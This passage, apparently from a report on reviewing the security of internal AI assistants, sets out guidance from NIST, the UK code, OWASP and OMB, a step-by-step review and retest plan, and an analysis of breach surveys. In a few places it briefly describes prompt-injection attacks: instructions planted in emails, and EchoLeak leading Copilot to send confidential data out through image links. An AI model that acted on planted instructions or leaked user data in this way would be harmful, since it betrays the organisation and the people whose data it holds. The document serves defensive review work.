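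US agencies must also choose security measures from NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53. NIST is writing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI system. One of the five planned overlays covers assistants built on language models, the closest match to an internal assistant. But as of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed only a concept paper and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI. An agency launching an assistant therefore has to do its own adaptation of the general catalogue.

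The UK science department, DSIT, published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, used it as the basis for a technical specification and then a European standard, EN 304 223. The code counts employees among a system's end-users, so it covers internal tools. It also sets duties for "system operators", which include companies that deploy assistants they bought.

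Two other voluntary documents focus on testing. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the work into four areas: the model, its implementation, the surrounding system, and behaviour in use. Singapore's *Starter Kit* for testing language-model applications, from the regulator IMDA, covers risks including data disclosure and hostile prompts. It draws on the pilot in which Vulcan tested the manufacturer's chatbot.

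The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets binding rules for federal agencies' own AI in memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025. The memorandum's minimum practices, which include testing before deployment, apply only to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An assistant that searches files and drafts emails would usually fall outside that definition. Its security review would fall under FISMA, which also governed StateChat's authorisation.

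| Document | Who must follow it | Does it cover purely internal tools? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile | No one | Yes |
| NIST's SP 800-53 controls | Federal agencies | Yes |
| NIST's overlay for assistants | No one yet, as NIST has not published it | Planned |
| UK code and ETSI standard | No one, unless a contract requires it | Yes |
| OWASP's guide | No one | Yes |
| Singapore's kit | No one | Yes |
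| OMB's memorandum | Federal agencies | Inventory, yes; minimum practices, only for high-impact uses |

### The review in order

Suppose the buyer's manufacturing company wants to launch an assistant that searches contracts and reads email. A full review would go through these steps.

1. **Register the tool.** The company records the owner, supplier, model, connected data and available actions. NIST's profile recommends an inventory, but lets organisations define exemptions for generative AI embedded in other software. That exemption would be a mistake for an assistant like Copilot, which comes inside office software and can open a whole mailbox. OMB requires agencies to update their inventories every year.
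2. **Classify the data.** Federal agencies rate the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high, and the highest rating applies to the whole system. For an assistant, the rating should reflect everything it can open. The builders may expect questions about haulage, but the index may also contain pay reviews.
3. **Make a threat model.** The UK code expects both developers and operators to analyse threats, and to do so again when someone adds or changes a setting.
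4. **Test the software.** This step covers the login, endpoints, database and cloud settings, where CodeWall found its ways in. NIST's standard set of controls includes penetration testing only for high-impact systems, though agencies can add it for others.
5. **Red team the assistant.** The UK code says operators must test before deployment, and recommends independent testers with relevant skills. It also says developers should share their own findings with operators. A company buying an assistant can ask for those findings before it designs its tests.
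6. **Repair and retest.** Federal agencies must keep a dated plan for fixing known weaknesses. A private company would benefit from one too, since Cobalt's customers left most of the high-risk flaws in their AI applications unfixed.
7. **Have a named person accept the remaining risk.** In a federal agency, a senior official signs the authority to operate and answers for the decision. The signatory should see which input paths the testers left out, and should preferably not be the manager whose bonus depends on the launch date.
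8. **Release in stages.** Builders usually add users in waves. It is also worth adding input paths in waves, perhaps starting with typed questions, then contracts, then email. OMB exempts small, time-limited pilots from its minimum practices under certain conditions. This makes experiments easier, but a pilot with 50 users and full access to their mail still exposes 50 mailboxes.
9. **Watch for changes that require a new review.** The approval applies to the assistant that the company tested, and the assistant will soon be different.

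### Changes that should trigger a new review

The UK code recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, but companies have to decide which updates are major. Even a one-line edit to a system prompt can remove the rule that stopped the assistant from acting on instructions in emails.

| Change | New risk | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| New data source | Text from new authors, and new files to leak | Planted instructions and marker documents in that source, from several job roles |
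| New tool | A new way to send data out or cause damage | A leak test through the tool, and a check of its approval step |
| New model | Different responses to the same attacks | All saved attacks, plus some adaptive ones |
| Edited system prompt | A missing or weaker rule | Saved attacks and leak tests that depend on the prompt |

A company's list of changes should also include opening a private tool to the internet, which may have exposed Lilli's endpoints, and giving access to a new group, such as contractors.

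Most retests can be short. If the company has saved its attacks as automated tests, it can run them overnight after a prompt edit and involve people only when a result gets worse. A new email connection calls for more testing because the saved tests don't cover attacks through it.

The company also has to notice when its tool changes. For a tool built in-house, it can do this with an audit log of edits to system prompts, which the UK code recommends. A company that buys its assistant may not know when the supplier changes the model. Under the code, developers should help operators prepare for model changes, for example with early access or fixed versions. If a supplier offers neither, the buyer can run its saved tests on a schedule, perhaps weekly, and treat an unexplained change in the results as a sign that the tool has changed.

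### How many organisations review their AI tools

The best-known figures measure different things. They come from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), which summarises IBM's latest breach report, and a November survey by the security company BlackFog, covered in Mitchell's *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (2026).

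| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 804 executives, academics, and civil-society and public-sector security leaders | A process to assess AI tools' security before deployment | 64% had one | The Forum, with the consultancy Accenture |
| IBM | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | Attacks on AI models or applications, and access controls for AI | About one in five had such an attack, and 92% of those lacked proper controls | IBM, with research by the Ponemon Institute |
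| Mitchell, on BlackFog | 400 IT security decision-makers at UK and US companies with over 500 staff | Exposure of sensitive data through AI tools | 47% had experienced it | BlackFog |

Only the Forum's survey asked about checks before launch, specifically whether the organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deployment. The share answering yes rose from 37% in the previous edition, the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), to 64% in the newer one. The previous edition had 321 qualified respondents, selected from replies from 57 countries, and the newer one had 804, selected from replies from 99 countries. The rise is too large to be chance in random samples of this size, but the samples were not random and different people answered each time, so some of it could reflect who took part. I still expect most of it to be real,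 because far more organisations had AI tools to assess by autumn 2025, when the newer survey ran.

The 64% consists of 40% of organisations that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them once. A single assessment would miss every change in the retest table. So at most 40% of these organisations had anything like the full sequence, and probably far fewer, because "a process" could mean anything from months of attacks to a questionnaire that the supplier fills in. McKinsey could have answered yes because it had a written policy, even while Lilli's endpoints were open to the internet.

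IBM found that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked AI access controls, but missing controls were common throughout its sample. Only 40% of all the breached organisations applied access controls to AI models and data. If the two figures measure the same controls, about 48% of the organisations without an AI-related breach had them, compared with 8% of those with one. That large gap makes access controls sensible to check before launch, but it doesn't establish that missing controls caused the breaches. Investigators look hardest for missing controls after an attack, and companies that use more AI have more systems to attack.

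Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* makes a similar point about IBM's cost figures. IBM associates identity and access management with breaches that cost about $226,000 less, but it measures each factor in isolation. The difference is also less than 5% of the average breach cost of $4.99 million.

According to IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025), 13% of organisations in its sample had an AI-related breach, and 97% of those lacked proper controls. The share rose to one in five the next year, but that rise was among companies that had already suffered a breach of some kind, so it doesn't measure the risk to an average company.

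IBM also puts the average cost of a prompt injection incident at $5.89 million. Only about 120 of the 602 organisations had AI incidents, and these were of several types, so a few expensive cases could have moved that average a long way. The finding that root causes often included compromised APIs, vulnerable applications and cloud misconfigurations is more useful for a reviewer. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) reports these causes at about one in five affected companies. That share is enough to justify testing the software around the model, but too small to support Joos's remark that the problem rarely starts with the model.

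### What BlackFog's 47% means

BlackFog asked security leaders about sensitive data exposure at their organisations. "Exposure" could include an employee pasting a client's contract into a chatbot, even if nobody outside the company read it, so the 47% is not a count of attacks or known thefts.

Among the organisations that reported an exposure, 77% said an approved tool was involved, which is about 36% of the whole sample (0.47 × 0.77). *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools* (Coker, 2026) describes the 77% as a share of incidents, but it is a share of organisations, so a company with twenty incidents counts only once. The figure doesn't show that approved tools are more dangerous than unapproved ones, because employees may use them more and security teams can see more of what happens in them.

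The true number of exposures could be higher. Only 48% of respondents could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools, so many of the others may not know what they lost. BlackFog sells software for controlling what data reaches AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The survey is more informative about the gap between policies and controls. Of the respondents, 98% had a policy on using AI, while 56% backed it with comprehensive technical controls. In answer to another question, 35% said they had written rules about what employees must not type into a prompt but no technical means of enforcing them. Only about eight respondents lacked a policy, too few to show whether policies reduce exposure. Having a policy doesn't guarantee protection, though, since nearly half of the sample had an exposure.

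### Slow queues and hasty approvals

Employees may not wait for a review to finish. In a separate survey of 2,000 employees at UK and US companies with more than 500 staff, published in January, BlackFog (2026) found that 86% used AI tools for work at least weekly and 49% used tools their employer had not approved. Another 34% admitted using free versions of approved tools, which may lack the data protections in the company's contract. BlackFog links this behaviour to deadlines and pressure to be productive.

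These figures support the builders' argument that slow approval has its own risks. The World Economic Forum wants more assessment but also warns that too many controls create friction.

Haste is also a concern. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* quotes IBM's 2025 report, which criticised "do-it-now AI adoption" that skips security and governance. BlackFog's 77% figure shows that approval alone doesn't keep data safe. An assistant connected to a contract store can leak far more than an employee would paste.

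Neither BlackFog survey measures the trade-off directly. The employees in the January survey may not have been waiting for an approved tool, and some may have preferred the unapproved one anyway. It's also possible that the approved tools in the November survey had been tested. A company could provide better evidence by shortening its review queue and comparing the use of unapproved tools, and the leaks through approved ones, before and after the change.

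Queues can grow quickly when every request gets the same review. A team that has 20 working days a month and spends five days on each review can finish four reviews a month. If six requests arrive each month, 24 are waiting after a year, and a new request takes about six months to reach the front. If three of the six are simple tools that need only half a day each, and the three risky ones still get five days each, the month's work falls to 16.5 days and no queue forms.

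### Sorting requests by risk

Bain's *Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) reports that requests to use generative AI had overwhelmed the risk teams at most financial firms. Leading firms responded by sorting the risks into eight categories, such as vendor problems and information security, and preparing controls for each in advance. Reviewers then spend their time on the risk that remains.

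Ready-made controls save a lot of repeated work, but their usefulness depends on the list of risks they are meant to address. For information security, Bain recommends better access management and a private cloud, which help with stolen accounts and exposed servers but would do little about an instruction planted in a client's email. A firm using this approach would need to add planted text to its list of risks.

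In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gave bank examiners a different way to sort AI uses. It suggests ranking them by the consequences of failure, how much authority the AI has, and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication. For example, a simple program that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model limited to internal drafting (OCC, 2026). The framework creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), though a bank would be wise to expect examiners' questions to follow it.

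Ranking by consequences is sensible, but the word "internal" can mislead. A drafting tool that receives only typed text deserves a quick review. Copilot also drafts for internal users, yet EchoLeak made it send out confidential data although it had no authority to make payments or send email. A form that covers only what the assistant may do would have put Copilot in too low a tier.

Willison's three conditions for data theft (access to private data, exposure to outsiders' text and a way to send data out) make a better first filter for internal assistants. A translation tool for public brochures might get a half-day check. An assistant that searches confidential contracts, some drafted by outsiders, but has no outside connections might get permission tests and a check that it can't send anything out. An assistant that meets all three should get the full sequence. The form also needs a question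 about damage, such as whether the tool can delete files.

The person requesting the tool usually completes the form and wants a quick answer, so reviewers should check the form against the actual list of connections. They should also repeat the sorting after each change, since one new connector can move a half-day tool into the top tier.

### Finding out whether a review works

Researchers have rarely tested whether organisations that follow this guidance suffer fewer leaks. NIST's generative AI profile cautions that current pre-deployment tests may be inadequate or poorly matched to real use. The steps are reasonable because they address failures that have happened, such as Lilli's open endpoints and Copilot's image links. It is much less clear how much each step reduces the risk, or whether a company with a small budget should spend it on red teaming or on cleaning up file permissions.

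A company can partly measure how well its own review works by planting faults. Before the review, one engineer adds ten faults to a copy of the assistant without telling the reviewers what they are. These might include an endpoint without a login, a system prompt that ordinary users can edit, and a folder whose old permissions are still in the index. If the reviewers find six, the company learns which kinds of serious problems its review misses. Ten faults are too few for a precise estimate, since finding six is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones.

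Past reviews also provide evidence if the company recorded which faults each one found and whether it delayed or changed a launch. If 30 reviews in a row changed nothing, the tools may all have been sound, but a test with planted faults would be a good next step.
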